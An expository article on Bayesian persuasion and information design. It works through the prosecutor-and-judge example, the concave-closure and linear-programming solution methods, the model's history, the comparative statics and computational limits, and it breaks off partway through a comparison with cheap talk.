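# Bayesian persuasion: how a sender who commits to truthful reports can still steer a rational receiver

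## The model and the example of the prosecutor and the judge

Bayesian persuasion is a model in the economics of information with two parties, a sender and a receiver. The receiver has a decision to make and lacks a relevant fact. The sender cares what she decides and controls what she can find out. He cannot pay her, threaten her or lie to her, so he can influence her only through information. "Bayesian" describes the receiver, who is fully rational and revises her probabilities by Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow 2011) gave the model its name and standard form. Economists have since applied it to school grades, bank stress tests, medical research and police patrols, among many other uses reviewed in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica 2019). The wider field is called information design. *Information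 Design* (Bergemann and Morris 2019) describes the typical designer as someone who cannot change outcomes or force anyone to act, but who influences behaviour through the information he provides.

The main result is that a sender who chooses in advance how he will report, and then reports truthfully, can still change how often a rational receiver does what he wants, even though she knows his rule and knows he chose it for his own ends. In the example that Kamenica and Gentzkow made famous, a judge who knows that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty convicts 60 of the 100, although nobody lies to her and she reasons correctly.

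### The parts of the model and the order of moves

The *state* is the fact that matters for the decision but is unknown to the receiver. In a trial, it is the defendant's guilt or innocence. The receiver's *prior* is the probability she gives to each state before she hears anything. In the standard model, the sender has the same prior and no inside knowledge of the case when he makes his choice.

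The sender chooses a *reporting rule*, which gives the probability of each possible report in each state. In a laboratory test, for example, the rule is how often the test shows a match for guilty people and how often it does for innocent ones, and the *report* is the result on one particular sample. Kamenica lists half a dozen names for the rule, including "information structure" and "experiment", and settles on "signal", a word that other economists reserve for the individual report.

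After the report the receiver holds a *posterior*, her revised probability for each state, and she takes the action that is best for her given that posterior. Her *default action* is what she would do on the prior alone. Kamenica sets out the order of moves in six steps:

1. The sender chooses a reporting rule.
2. The receiver learns which rule he chose.
3. Chance settles the state, according to the prior.
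4. Chance draws a report, with the probabilities that the rule gives for that state.
5. The receiver sees the report.
6. She updates her belief and acts.

The sender moves only once, at the start. He does not choose what to report after seeing the evidence, so the receiver does not have to guess what he is hiding.

Bayes's rule is what she uses at step six, and it is easiest to follow by counting people. Suppose the prior probability of guilt is 0.3 and the prosecutor orders a test that shows a match for 90 percent of the guilty and 20 percent of the innocent. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and 27 of them match. Another 70 are innocent, and 14 of them match. So a match comes up 41 times, and in 27 of the 41 the defendant is guilty. The posterior after a match is 27/41, or about 0.66. Written as a formula:

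posterior of guilt = (prior of guilt × probability of this report if guilty) ÷ (overall probability of this report)

The other 59 defendants do not match, and only 3 of them are guilty, which gives a posterior of about 0.05.

The two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the prior: 0.41 × 0.66 plus 0.59 × 0.05 is 0.30. Every reporting rule meets this requirement, which economists call *Bayes plausibility*. A sender therefore cannot raise a rational receiver's average belief in guilt. If some reports raise her belief, others must lower it, so he can choose only how her beliefs spread around the average.

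### What "truthful" and "commitment" mean

Both words have narrow meanings in this model, and much of the surprise in the result disappears once they are clear.

A report is *truthful* if the sender passes on what the announced rule produced, without altering or withholding it. In the working-paper version of *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) used the courtroom oath to describe this condition: the sender must tell the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth. But the "whole truth" here means everything the investigation found, and the sender chose what the investigation could find. Suppose a test gives the result "g" for every guilty person and for some innocent ones. When the prosecutor tells the judge that an innocent defendant's test came out "g", he is being truthful, because that was the result. The judge also knows how often innocent people get that result.

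*Commitment* means that the sender fixes the rule before the case arises and cannot depart from it, and that the receiver knows the rule. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's account, the sender commits both to disclose everything he learns and to limit what he learns. His influence comes from the second commitment, which is less familiar.

In a courtroom, the law supplies much of the prosecutor's commitment to disclose what he finds. Kamenica points to *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor violates due process when he fails to disclose evidence favourable to the accused. He will gladly hand over evidence against the accused. He can still choose whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. A school that grades its students makes a different sort of commitment. It may already know every student's ability, but it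 commits to a public policy that sets how ability turns into grades for all its students, so an employer who sees a B knows what kinds of student get one.

The model can accommodate two features of real investigations. First, a prosecutor can order another test when the first one disappoints him. Kamenica notes that a plan of the form "test this, and if the result is such-and-such, test that as well" is itself a reporting rule, which the prosecutor could have chosen at the start. Second, no investigator can discover the whole truth about a crime. One can therefore redefine the state as the result of the most thorough investigation available, and the sender then chooses how precisely to report that result.

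### The investigation

The judge gets a payoff of 1 for convicting a guilty defendant or acquitting an innocent one, and 0 for either mistake. She therefore convicts when her posterior probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both start with a prior probability of guilt of 0.3.

With no report, the judge acquits everyone, because the probability of guilt is 0.3, below the 0.5 she needs to convict. Under full disclosure, where the investigation always reveals the state, she convicts exactly the guilty, 30 defendants in 100. An honest prosecutor can get more convictions with the fallible test described above. A match raises the judge's probability of guilt to 0.66, so she convicts all 41 defendants who match. They include 14 innocent people, which more than makes up for the 3 guilty people the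 test misses.

The best investigation for him, as Kamenica and Gentzkow show, has two possible reports, "g" and "i". It gives "g" for every guilty defendant. For an innocent one it gives "g" with probability 3/7 and "i" with probability 4/7. Since 3/7 of 70 is 30, the outcomes per 100 defendants are these:

| | Report "g": judge convicts | Report "i": judge acquits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
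| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

She convicts 60, twice as many as under full disclosure, and half of those she convicts are innocent.

The judge knows the table as well as the prosecutor does, yet she convicts when the report is "g". Sixty defendants in 100 get that report and 30 of the 60 are guilty, so the probability that a defendant with a "g" is guilty is 0.5, and an acquittal is as likely to be a mistake as a conviction. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she settles such ties in the sender's favour, which here means convicting. The assumption makes little difference, because if the investigation gave "g" to 29 innocent defendants instead of 30, her posterior would be 30/59, slightly more than a half. She would then strictly prefer to convict, and the prosecutor would get 59 convictions instead of 60.

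The judge should not discount the evidence just because she knows what the prosecutor wants. Discounting would make sense if he could look at the evidence before deciding what to tell her. But he chose the investigation before anyone knew anything about this defendant, and he would have chosen the same one whether the defendant was guilty or innocent, so she can learn nothing about the defendant from his choice. His motive does explain why the investigation incriminates an innocent defendant with probability 3/7 rather than zero, but the judge has already used that probability to work out her posterior, and discounting the report again would count the same thing twice. *A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005) makes the relevant distinction: the other side can infer something from a refusal to pass on information, but not from an open decision not to look for it.

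The prosecutor gains because news changes the judge's decision only when it makes her more confident of guilt. Any informative investigation must sometimes make her more confident and sometimes less. If it raises her confidence enough, she convicts a defendant she would otherwise have acquitted. If it lowers her confidence, the prosecutor loses nothing, because she was going to acquit anyway. He therefore makes the bad news as bad as possible, so that the judge is certain 40 defendants are innocent. This lets him raise her confidence in the guilt of as many others as possible to the minimum needed for conviction.

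The prosecutor gets 60 convictions, but he would lose them all if his investigation reported "g" for any more of the innocent. Suppose it reports "g" for half of them. Then 65 defendants get a "g" and only 30 of them are guilty, so the judge's posterior after "g" is 0.46 and she acquits everyone. If every defendant gets a "g", the report carries no information, and she again acquits everyone.

### The general formula

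The same reasoning applies to any case with two states and two actions in which the sender always wants the same action. Let *p* be the prior probability of the state in which that action is right for the receiver, and *t* her threshold, the lowest posterior probability of that state at which she takes the action. In the courtroom, *p* is 0.3 and *t* is 0.5.

If *p* is at or above *t*, the receiver always takes the favoured action when she learns nothing new, so the sender should tell her nothing.

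If *p* is below *t*, there is a limit to how often any reporting rule can lead the receiver to take the favoured action. Let *F* be the share of cases in which she takes it. Her posterior is at least *t* whenever she does, so the state is favourable in at least a fraction *t* of those cases, which is at least *t* × *F* of all cases. The state is favourable in only *p* of all cases, so *t* × *F* cannot exceed *p*, and *F* cannot exceed *p*/*t*.

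The sender can reach the ceiling. Let the rule always give "g" in the favourable state, and give "g" with probability *q* in the other. The posterior after "g" is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). Setting this equal to *t* and solving gives

*q* = *p*(1 − *t*) / ((1 − *p*)*t*)

and "g" then occurs with total probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*, which simplifies to *p*/*t*. With the courtroom numbers *q* is 3/7 and *p*/*t* is 0.6. Putting the two cases together, under the sender's best rule the receiver takes the favoured action with probability

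min(1, *p* / *t*)

A more demanding receiver is harder to steer. A judge who convicts only at 0.9, closer to what "beyond reasonable doubt" suggests, would convict a third of defendants, and a tenth of those convicted would be innocent. The threshold of 0.5 simplifies the arithmetic but also makes the example more dramatic: the prosecutor gains 30 convictions per 100 defendants over full disclosure, compared with about 3 at a threshold of 0.9.

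The formula also applies to a sender with good intentions. Kamenica retells a model of speed traps that Lazear published in 2006, in which the police are the sender and drivers are the receiver. The state is whether an officer is watching a given mile of road, and the report is which mile it is. Suppose there are 10 officers for 100 miles, each able to watch one mile, and a driver slows down only if the chance of an officer is at least 0.2. If the officers pick their spots at random each day, the chance is 0.1 everywhere and drivers speed on all 100 miles. If the officers always sit in the same ten places, drivers slow down on those ten miles. The formula gives 0.1/0.2, so the police can get drivers to slow down on half the road. They do this by announcing that they will patrol one particular stretch of 50 miles and choose their spots at random within it. The chance of an officer on each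 mile of that stretch is then exactly 0.2, so drivers slow down along all of it.

In both examples the receiver switches from one action to another when her belief crosses a threshold, and changes in belief that don't cross it have no effect. The sender could not gain if her response changed in proportion to her belief. Suppose a court imposed a fine in strict proportion to the probability of guilt. The average probability is 0.3 whatever the investigation, so the average fine would stay the same too, and a prosecutor who wanted to collect as much money as possible would gain nothing by designing the evidence. Brocas and Carrillo make the same observation about the chairman of a hiring committee. If the chance that the committee votes for a candidate rises in a straight line with the quality that discussion reveals, the chairman gains nothing by controlling the discussion.

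### Where the idea came from

The mathematics is about forty years older than the name "Bayesian persuasion". Between 1965 and 1968, Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns worked on the dynamics of arms-control negotiations, according to the publisher's summary of Aumann's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. They wrote up their results as reports to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which for decades were cited more than they were read. In his review of the book, Sorin recalls coming across them in 1978 as mysterious codes, such as "ACDA ST/80", in another paper's references. He got hold of three only because a colleague gave him copies. The book finally put the reports in print in 1995.

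Aumann and Maschler studied how much an informed player should reveal when two players repeat the same game and only one of them knows which game it is. If the informed player acts on its knowledge, its actions reveal that knowledge. *Games with incomplete information* (Forges, 2019) explains that this worried people in the middle of the Cold War because American forces would reveal what they knew by using it. Aumann and Maschler found that by randomising its early moves in a way that depends on what it knows, the informed player can lead the other to any set of posteriors that average to the prior. Game theorists call this result the splitting lemma, and Bayesian persuasion relies on it.

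The two settings differ, though how much is disputed. Kamenica and Gentzkow described the older problem as mathematically analogous to their own, partly because its equilibrium concept "implicitly allow[s] for commitment". Forges quotes the phrase with a "sic" and calls the claim disputable. In the arms-control model, the informed player knows the state from the beginning and nothing binds him to a plan for revealing it, so he can only follow a plan that he would not want to abandon once he knows which game he is in. The prosecutor's plan does not have to meet this condition, because he chooses his investigation without knowing the state and can count on its result reaching the judge unaltered. Forges seems right here, since the persuasion model differs from related models precisely in what the sender can promise.

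Brocas and Carrillo came closest to the courtroom result, in the 2005 working paper and then in *Influence through ignorance* (2007). Their sender is a "leader", for instance the chairman of a committee, who never holds any private information. Evidence arrives piece by piece and everyone sees it, but he controls when to stop. Brocas and Carrillo prove that if belief in some proposition starts at *p*, and he stops when it reaches either a higher level *H* or a lower level *L*, it reaches *H* first with probability (*p* − *L*)/(*H* − *L*). Suppose the chairman calls the vote as soon as the committee is ready to side with him, and otherwise continues the discussion until the committee is almost certain that the facts are against him. Then *H* is the committee's threshold and *L* is close to zero, so he wins with probability *p*/*H*, which is the formula derived above. With *p* = 0.3 and *H*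 = 0.5, their expression for the chance of a favourable decision when the facts are against the leader gives 3/7, the same as the prosecutor's figure, although they derive it quite differently. They also found that, so long as the pieces of evidence are small, their accuracy affects how soon the committee reaches a stopping point but not the odds of which one it reaches.

In *Optimal Information Disclosure*, Rayo and Segal (2010) studied a sender with many items to offer, such as an internet platform showing advertisements. Some items are profitable for the sender but of little use to the receiver, and others are useful to the receiver but less profitable. The sender's profits are usually highest when both kinds get the same rating, so that the useful items serve as "baits" and the profitable ones as "switches". Rational users then click more on the less relevant advertisements because the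 platform has withheld the information they would need to tell the two kinds apart. An earlier draft (Rayo and Segal, 2009) stressed that these users are not being systematically fooled. Like the prosecutor, the platform commits to its rule before the item is randomly drawn.

Each of these papers dealt with a particular setting: an infinitely repeated game, a stream of evidence about two possible states, or a receiver whose outside options follow one convenient distribution. Kamenica and Gentzkow removed these restrictions by letting the sender and receiver have any preferences over any number of states and actions. They use the prosecutor example to show what their general theorem implies, with numbers anyone can check.

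## How the sender finds the best reporting rule

The prosecutor would be unlikely to guess that his best investigation uses a probability of 3/7. Kamenica gives two reasons why the sender's problem seems daunting. The sender has an enormous number of possible rules to search, and changing a rule alters both how often each report occurs and what the receiver does when she sees it. Kamenica and Gentzkow avoid both difficulties by searching over the receiver's beliefs. The sender first decides which posteriors he would like her to hold, and how often, and then works back to a rule that produces them.

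### From beliefs back to a rule

Every reporting rule splits the prior into posteriors that average back to it, which is the requirement of Bayes plausibility. The method depends on the converse: if a set of posteriors averages to the prior, some rule produces exactly that set. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove this by constructing the rule. Let *μ*₀(*ω*) be the prior probability of state *ω*, *μ*ₛ(*ω*) the probability the sender wants the receiver to give that state after report *s*, and *τ*(*μ*ₛ) how often he wants her to hold that posterior. In state *ω*, the rule should then give report *s* with probability

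*π*(*s* | *ω*) = *μ*ₛ(*ω*) *τ*(*μ*ₛ) ÷ *μ*₀(*ω*)

The product on the right is the probability that the report is *s* and the state is *ω*. Dividing it by the prior probability of the state gives the probability of the report in that state. By Bayes plausibility, the products for any one state add up to its prior probability, so the probabilities of the reports in that state add up to 1.

Suppose the prosecutor wants the judge's probability of guilt to end up at either 0.7 or 0.1. These average to her prior of 0.3 if 0.7 occurs a third of the time. The formula requires the test to incriminate a guilty defendant with probability 0.7 × 1/3 ÷ 0.3, or 7/9, and an innocent one with probability 0.3 × 1/3 ÷ 0.7, or 1/7. A test with these rates leaves the judge with the beliefs he chose. If he aims for 0.5 in 60 percent of cases and 0 in the rest, the formula gives 1 and 3/7, the rates of his best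 investigation. Bayes's rule requires only that the judge's possible beliefs, weighted by how often they occur, average to her prior.

### Reading the best rule off a graph

The sender next works out what the receiver would do at each belief she might hold, and what payoff he would expect as a result. Kamenica and Gentzkow write this expected payoff as v̂(*μ*). It depends on the belief through the receiver's action and, if the sender also cares about the state, through the probability of each state. The prosecutor cares only about the verdict, so his graph is a single step. His payoff is 0 at every probability of guilt below 0.5, where the judge acquits, and 1 from 0.5 upwards. It is 1 at exactly 0.5 because the judge is assumed to settle ties in his favour.

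Now take any rule with two reports, mark its two posteriors on the graph and join the two points with a straight line. The height of that line at the prior is the sender's average payoff, because the distances from the prior to the two posteriors determine how often each occurs. For the courtroom the heights are these:

| Investigation | Judge's possible posteriors | Height at the prior of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
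| None | 0.3 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 0 and 1 | 0.30 |
| Incriminates 7/9 of the guilty, 1/7 of the innocent | 0.1 and 0.7 | 0.33 |
| Matches 90% of the guilty, 20% of the innocent | 0.05 and 0.66 | 0.41 |
| The prosecutor's best | 0 and 0.5 | 0.60 |

To find the highest such line for every prior at once, the sender draws the *concave closure* of his payoff, which is the lowest concave curve on or above it. A curve is concave if it never dips below a straight line joining two of its points, so the closure looks like a string pulled tight over the top of the graph. In the courtroom example, it rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, then stays flat. Its height at the prior is the most any rule can earn him, which is 0.6 for a prior of 0.3. With a threshold of *t* instead of 0.5, the line has slope 1/*t*, which gives the formula *p*/*t* from the previous section.

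The graph also shows that the sender should aim for the posteriors at the two ends of the straight segment above the prior. The closure touches the payoff curve at those ends, so if the receiver already held either belief, the sender could gain nothing by telling her more. Kamenica and Gentzkow use this to show that a sender who has committed to an optimal rule never wants a further investigation, even when the first was vague and its result disappoints him.

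If the payoff curve is strictly convex, meaning that it bends upwards throughout, a straight line between any two of its points lies above it. Spreading the receiver's beliefs then always helps the sender, so full disclosure is best. If the curve is strictly concave, the line lies below it, so revealing nothing is best. If the curve is straight, as with the fine proportional to the probability of guilt, every reporting rule gives the sender the same expected payoff.

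With more than three states the graph is impossible to draw. If the receiver cares only about the average state, the sender's payoff can be plotted against that average instead. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this simpler graph correctly indicates whether the sender can gain, but may exaggerate how much. Suppose a car's value to each buyer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and she buys if she expects at least 0.7. At the prior average of 0.5, the closure of the simpler graph has a height of 0.5/0.7, which would mean selling to 71 percent of buyers. The other 29 percent would then have to expect a value of exactly 0, but almost nobody's value is 0. The best the seller can do is tell each buyer whether her value is above 0.4. The 60 percent above it then expect 0.7 and buy, compared with 30 percent under full disclosure.

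### Recommending actions instead of describing the state

An equivalent method uses no graph. Kamenica and Gentzkow's Proposition 1 states that if any rule gives the sender a certain payoff, so does a rule whose reports are recommended actions that the receiver follows. The sender can relabel each report in the original rule with the action it leads to, and the receiver will still take that action. For example, a judge who would convict after a fingerprint match and also after a DNA match will convict when she hears only "convict", because convicting is her best action in either case. The sender therefore never needs more reports than there are actions.

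The receiver must still want to follow the recommendation. Let *σ*(*a* | *ω*) be the probability that the rule recommends action *a* in state *ω*, let *u* be the receiver's payoff and let *v* be the sender's. The sender chooses *σ* to make

Σ *μ*₀(*ω*) *σ*(*a* | *ω*) *v*(*a*, *ω*), summed over all states and actions,

as large as possible. In each state the probabilities of the recommendations must add up to 1. And for every recommended action *a* and every alternative *a*′ he must satisfy an *obedience constraint*:

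Σ *μ*₀(*ω*) *σ*(*a* | *ω*) [*u*(*a*, *ω*) − *u*(*a*′, *ω*)] ≥ 0, summed over all states.

A receiver who hears "take action *a*" updates how likely she thinks each state is. The constraint requires that, given those probabilities, *a* be at least as good for her as *a*′. Bayes's rule divides both sides of the constraint by the overall probability of the recommendation, but as Bergemann and Morris point out, multiplying through by that probability removes it. The constraint then contains only sums of the unknown probabilities, each multiplied by a fixed number. This makes the sender's problem a *linear program*, a standard type of optimisation problem that ordinary software can solve.

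In the courtroom example, let *G* and *I* be the probabilities of recommending conviction for a guilty and an innocent defendant. The prosecutor wants to maximize 0.3*G* + 0.7*I*, and the judge convicts only if 0.3*G* is at least 0.7*I*. Raising *G* both adds convictions and loosens the constraint, so the prosecutor sets *G* to 1. The constraint then limits *I* to 3/7.

In an example from Bergemann and Morris, a government wants a firm to invest. Good and bad conditions are equally likely, and an investment loses 1 in bad conditions and earns *x*, a number between 0 and 1, in good ones. The obedience constraint limits the probability of recommending investment in bad conditions to at most *x* times the probability in good conditions. If *x* is 0.55, the government's best rule is to recommend investment always in good conditions and 55 percent of the time in bad ones. The firm then invests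 in 77.5 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent under full disclosure. Bergemann and Morris also plot every pair of recommendation probabilities for which the firm would follow the recommendations. These pairs form a triangle whose corners are silence, full disclosure and the government's best rule. The triangle depends only on the prior and the firm's payoffs, so one can work out which outcomes are possible before considering what the government wants. A government that shared the firm's interests would have the same options but choose full disclosure.

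The linear program is most useful where the sender's favourite action depends on the state. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, Dughmi and Xu (2015) describe a financial adviser and an investor who must choose between two stocks. Each stock is equally likely to be a dud, a solid company or an overvalued one. These three types have short-term returns of 0, slightly more than 1, and 2, and long-term returns of 0, 1 and 0. The investor cares only about short-term returns, while the adviser, perhaps to protect his reputation, cares about long-term returns.

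Under full disclosure, the investor buys an overvalued stock whenever there is one, so he ends up with a solid company a third of the time. He does no better if the adviser tells him nothing. Suppose the adviser recommends the solid company when exactly one of the stocks is solid, and otherwise picks a stock by tossing a coin. When exactly one is solid, the other is equally likely to be a dud or overvalued, so it returns 1 on average, slightly less than the solid company. In the coin-toss cases, neither stock is better on average. The investor therefore follows the advice and gets a solid company whenever one is available, which is 5/9 of the time. The adviser succeeds by concealing which stocks are overvalued. This improves the investor's long-term return, though by his own short-term standard he would have done better with full disclosure.

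### When the sender can gain

The sender gains from choosing the rule exactly when the concave closure lies above his payoff curve at the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow's Proposition 2 offers a test that does not require drawing either curve. They say there is *information the sender would share* if he could privately hold some belief that he would rather pass on than have the receiver take her default action. Without such a belief, he cannot gain, because every possible report leads to an action he likes no better than the default.

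If there is such information, the sender gains as long as the receiver's default action beats every alternative by some margin at the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call such a preference *discrete*. The proof uses a rule under which the judge's belief occasionally jumps to 0.7, where she convicts, and otherwise falls from 0.3 to 0.29, where she still acquits. The beliefs must average 0.3, so the jump happens in about 2.4 percent of cases. The prosecutor gets a conviction each time it does and loses nothing otherwise. This rule is far from his best, but it shows that he can gain.

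When the receiver has finitely many actions, the condition about margins holds at almost every prior, because she is exactly indifferent only in special cases. So a sender with any information he would share can nearly always gain. However, Kamenica and Gentzkow warn that the gain may become arbitrarily small as the number of actions grows. With a continuous range of actions, such as the size of a fine, there is no such margin, so the test cannot establish a gain.

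### Two marks of an optimal rule

Under the prosecutor's best investigation, the judge is certain the defendant is innocent when she acquits, and is indifferent between the two verdicts when she convicts. Both features hold in many other persuasion problems, and they help to show whether a sender has optimised a given rule.

Proposition 4 applies when the sender has a worst action, one he likes strictly less than any other in every state. If an optimal rule ever leads the receiver to take that action, she must be certain that it is right for her. The prosecutor's fallible test fails this condition because it misses 3 guilty defendants in every 100. If he changed the test to catch those 3, he would gain 3 convictions, and the judge would be more willing to convict after a match. The receiver need not be certain of the state itself. A car buyer who learns only that her value for the car is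 below 0.4 knows that she should not buy, even though she does not know the exact value.

Proposition 5 concerns the receiver's indifference between actions. If she strictly prefers the action the sender wants, the sender could add some unfavourable cases to the same report without changing what she does. For instance, after the prosecutor improves his test to catch all 30 guilty defendants, a match still covers only 14 innocent ones, so he can add 16 more before the judge becomes indifferent.

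The second result assumes that the sender can gain from persuasion, that there are finitely many actions, and that the receiver has no private information. Kamenica and Gentzkow also rule out the case where the sender likes some action at least as much as the receiver's choice at every belief, and exactly as much at some belief where she chooses a different action. A tiny change in his payoffs would remove this coincidence. Even under these conditions, the result guarantees the receiver's indifference only after reports that leave every state possible, or that lead to an action the sender would strictly prefer at any belief where she chooses something else.

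The adviser's rule shows why these conditions matter. It is optimal because it leads the investor to a solid company whenever there is one, yet the investor strictly prefers the recommended stock, if only slightly. A recommendation of the first stock rules out the case where only the second is solid, so it does not leave every state possible. The adviser also does not always want the investor to buy the first stock, so Proposition 5 does not apply.

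### A lobbyist who tells all or nothing

None of this means that a self-interested sender will always want to shade the evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a lobbyist who commissions a study to influence a politician. The state *ω*, between 0 and 1, is the policy that would be best for society. The politician wants her policy as close to *ω* as possible and loses the square of the distance between them, so she chooses her average estimate of *ω*. The lobbyist also suffers a squared loss, but measured from his own ideal policy:

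*αω* + (1 − *α*)*ω*\*

Here *ω*\* is a fixed policy greater than 1 that his employers lean towards, and *α*, between 0 and 1, measures how much their ideal policy changes with the public interest.

When one multiplies out his expected payoff at a given belief, most of the terms have the same average under every reporting rule. The only one that his choice affects is

(2*α* − 1) × (the politician's estimate of *ω*)²

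This is convex when *α* is greater than 1/2, so full disclosure is best for him. When *α* is less than 1/2, it is concave, so he should commission no study. When *α* is 1/2, all studies are equally good.

If *ω* rises by one unit, the lobbyist's ideal policy rises by *α*. A fully informed politician raises her policy by one unit, which is 1 − *α* more than he would like, while an uninformed one doesn't move, which is *α* less than he would like. When *α* is above 1/2, her overreaction is the smaller error, so he does better if she is fully informed. No partially informative study beats both options, because his payoff curve bends the same way everywhere.

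The size of *ω*\* does not affect how much the lobbyist wants to tell the politician. Suppose *ω* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and *α* is 0.75. With *ω*\* at 2, his average loss is 0.146 under full disclosure and 0.191 under silence. With *ω*\* at 10, both losses rise to more than 5.6, but the loss under full disclosure is still 0.045 lower. His employers' extreme position adds the same amount to his average loss whatever the politician learns. A sender can disagree strongly with the receiver about what to do and still prefer to inform her fully, as long as he wants her to respond to the facts.

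Kamenica and Gentzkow note that this is hard to reconcile with the observation that industry-funded research often seems to favour the industry. In their example, a tilted study is never the lobbyist's uniquely best choice. They suggest that if tilted studies do help lobbyists in practice, the audience may not be fully rational, the lobbyists may be able to distort results afterwards, or their payoffs may differ from those in the example. The last possibility seems quite ordinary. A politician who must vote yes or no has a threshold, like the judge, so a lobbyist who only wants a yes should design his study as the prosecutor does.

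### Why closer interests can mean less information

A sender can reveal either more or less as his interests and the receiver's come closer together. The lobbyist reveals more when *α* rises past 1/2, but the prosecutor reveals less. Suppose the judge convicts at a probability of guilt of 0.4 instead of 0.5, which brings her wishes closer to the prosecutor's. Out of every 100 defendants, his best investigation now incriminates 45 innocent ones instead of 30, so she learns less from it. If her threshold falls to 0.3, she convicts everyone by default and he investigates nothing. If she convicts only at 0.9, she gets something close to full disclosure.

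The sender has more reason to inform the receiver when her responses to information move closer to what he wants. But she also needs less persuading, so he can get the action he wants with weaker evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow call preferences *more aligned* if, at every belief, the sender still likes the receiver's choice at least as much as any action he previously ranked no higher than that choice. They show that closer alignment never lowers the payoff he can reach, but they leave open when it makes him more informative.

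Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, supply much of the missing answer for senders whose payoff depends only on the receiver's average estimate of the state. They call a new payoff curve "coarsely more convex" than the old one if, whenever the old curve stays on or below the straight line between two of its points, the new curve stays on or below its own line over the same stretch, and strictly below it wherever the old curve was strictly below. This condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that the sender will not choose a strictly less informative rule, whatever the prior. Raising the lobbyist's *α* makes the curve coarsely more convex, but lowering the judge's threshold does not. Between beliefs of 0 and 0.5, the old step curve lies below its line, while the new one lies above its line at 0.45.

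When there are more than two states, guaranteeing that the sender becomes more informative also requires any valley in the old curve to be wide, shallow and steep-sided, like a crater. Curello and Sinander call this requirement demanding and conclude that the effect of changing the sender's payoff often depends heavily on the prior. They also find a simple condition that is sufficient, and almost necessary, for closer interests to make the payoff coarsely more convex. Without checking that condition, one cannot assume that a sender whose interests are closer to the receiver's will tell her more.

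### The cost of computing the best rule

The linear program has one unknown for every combination of state and action. With two stocks, the adviser's problem has nine states and 18 unknowns. With 20 stocks, each of three possible types, it has about 3.5 billion states and nearly 70 billion unknowns. Dughmi and Xu ask when a computer can find the best rule without solving the full program.

If the stocks' payoffs are independent draws from the same distribution, the adviser's best rule can be computed in a time that grows only moderately with the number of stocks. Dughmi and Xu show this using known results about auctions, since recommending one stock out of many resembles awarding one item to one of many bidders. They also give a simpler rule that labels each stock "high" or "low" independently of the others. If no payoff is negative, this simpler rule earns the adviser at least 63 percent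 of the maximum.

Computing the adviser's best expected payoff is "#P-hard" when the stocks differ from one another, even if they are independent. Kamenica explains the term with a travelling salesman. Determining whether any route takes him through a list of cities within a given mileage is already hard, and problems in the class #P involve counting such routes. Dughmi and Xu leave open whether an adviser could make optimal recommendations case by case without calculating their average payoff.

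They get round the difficulty by accepting a result slightly short of the best. Their last method works for any pattern of payoffs if the sender can draw sample cases from the prior. He mixes the real case in with the samples, solves the linear program for that collection alone and issues the recommendation it gives for the real case. His payoff falls short of the best possible by at most a small amount *ε*, and the receiver can gain at most *ε* by ignoring a recommendation. The running time grows as a polynomial in the number of actions and in 1/*ε*. That is fast by the standards of the theory, but with two actions, payoffs between −1 and 1 and an *ε* of 0.1, their proof uses tens of millions of samples.

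Dughmi and Xu prove that a sender who relies on samples cannot in general avoid either loss. In the courtroom example, the prosecutor's best rule for a prior of 0.3 leaves the judge exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting. If the true share of guilty defendants is 0.299, the same rule raises her belief in guilt only to 0.499, and she acquits everyone. No fixed number of samples can reliably distinguish two priors that are close enough together, so the prosecutor must either leave a margin and lose some convictions or risk recommending a conviction that the judge would be slightly better off refusing.

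These results limit how well a sender can optimise, but he can still steer the receiver without the best rule. The prosecutor's fallible test was far from optimal, yet it served him better than full disclosure. An adviser who labels identical stocks one at a time gets most of the achievable payoff with little calculation.

However, the approximation depends on Dughmi and Xu's assumption that the receiver follows a recommendation whenever it is within *ε* of her best action. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) studies a receiver who may take any action that is nearly best for her, including one the sender did not recommend. Rules that only recommend actions can then give the sender as little as half of what he could get, even in examples with two actions and three states. Relabelling each report with the action it leads to no longer works,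 so the sender needs a richer set of reports.

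## Why fixing the rule in advance can add to the sender's power

The prosecutor's 60 convictions depend on his commitment to the investigation he announced. To see how much the commitment helps him, suppose he has made none and already knows whether each defendant is guilty, with the rest of the example unchanged. The number of convictions he can win then depends on what he is free to say and whether the judge can check it.

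Economists had studied two versions of this situation decades before Bayesian persuasion had a name. In *cheap talk*, the sender can say anything at no cost and nothing binds him. In *verifiable disclosure*, he may withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Frechette (2017) treats both, along with Bayesian persuasion, as special cases of one game, which differ in whether messages are verifiable and whether the sender can commit. For the courtroom, the results per 100 defendants are these:

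| | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verifiable disclosure, when the judge knows the prosecutor is informed | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Commitment to a rule of his choice | 30 | 30 | 60 |

### Cheap talk

If some statement, such as "I am certain this man did it", led the judge to convict, the prosecutor would make it about every defendant. The judge knows this, so the statement leaves her probability of guilt at 0.3 and she acquits. No statement can win him a conviction, even of the 30 defendants he could truthfully call guilty. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, proves this more generally for a model with two states and two messages. If the sender cares only about the receiver's action and always prefers a higher one, no message can raise her action above what she would do without hearing from him.

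Talk can carry information when the sender wants different things in different states. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who knows a number that matters to both sides and whose ideal action differs from the receiver's. They found that the sender divides the possible numbers into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the true number.

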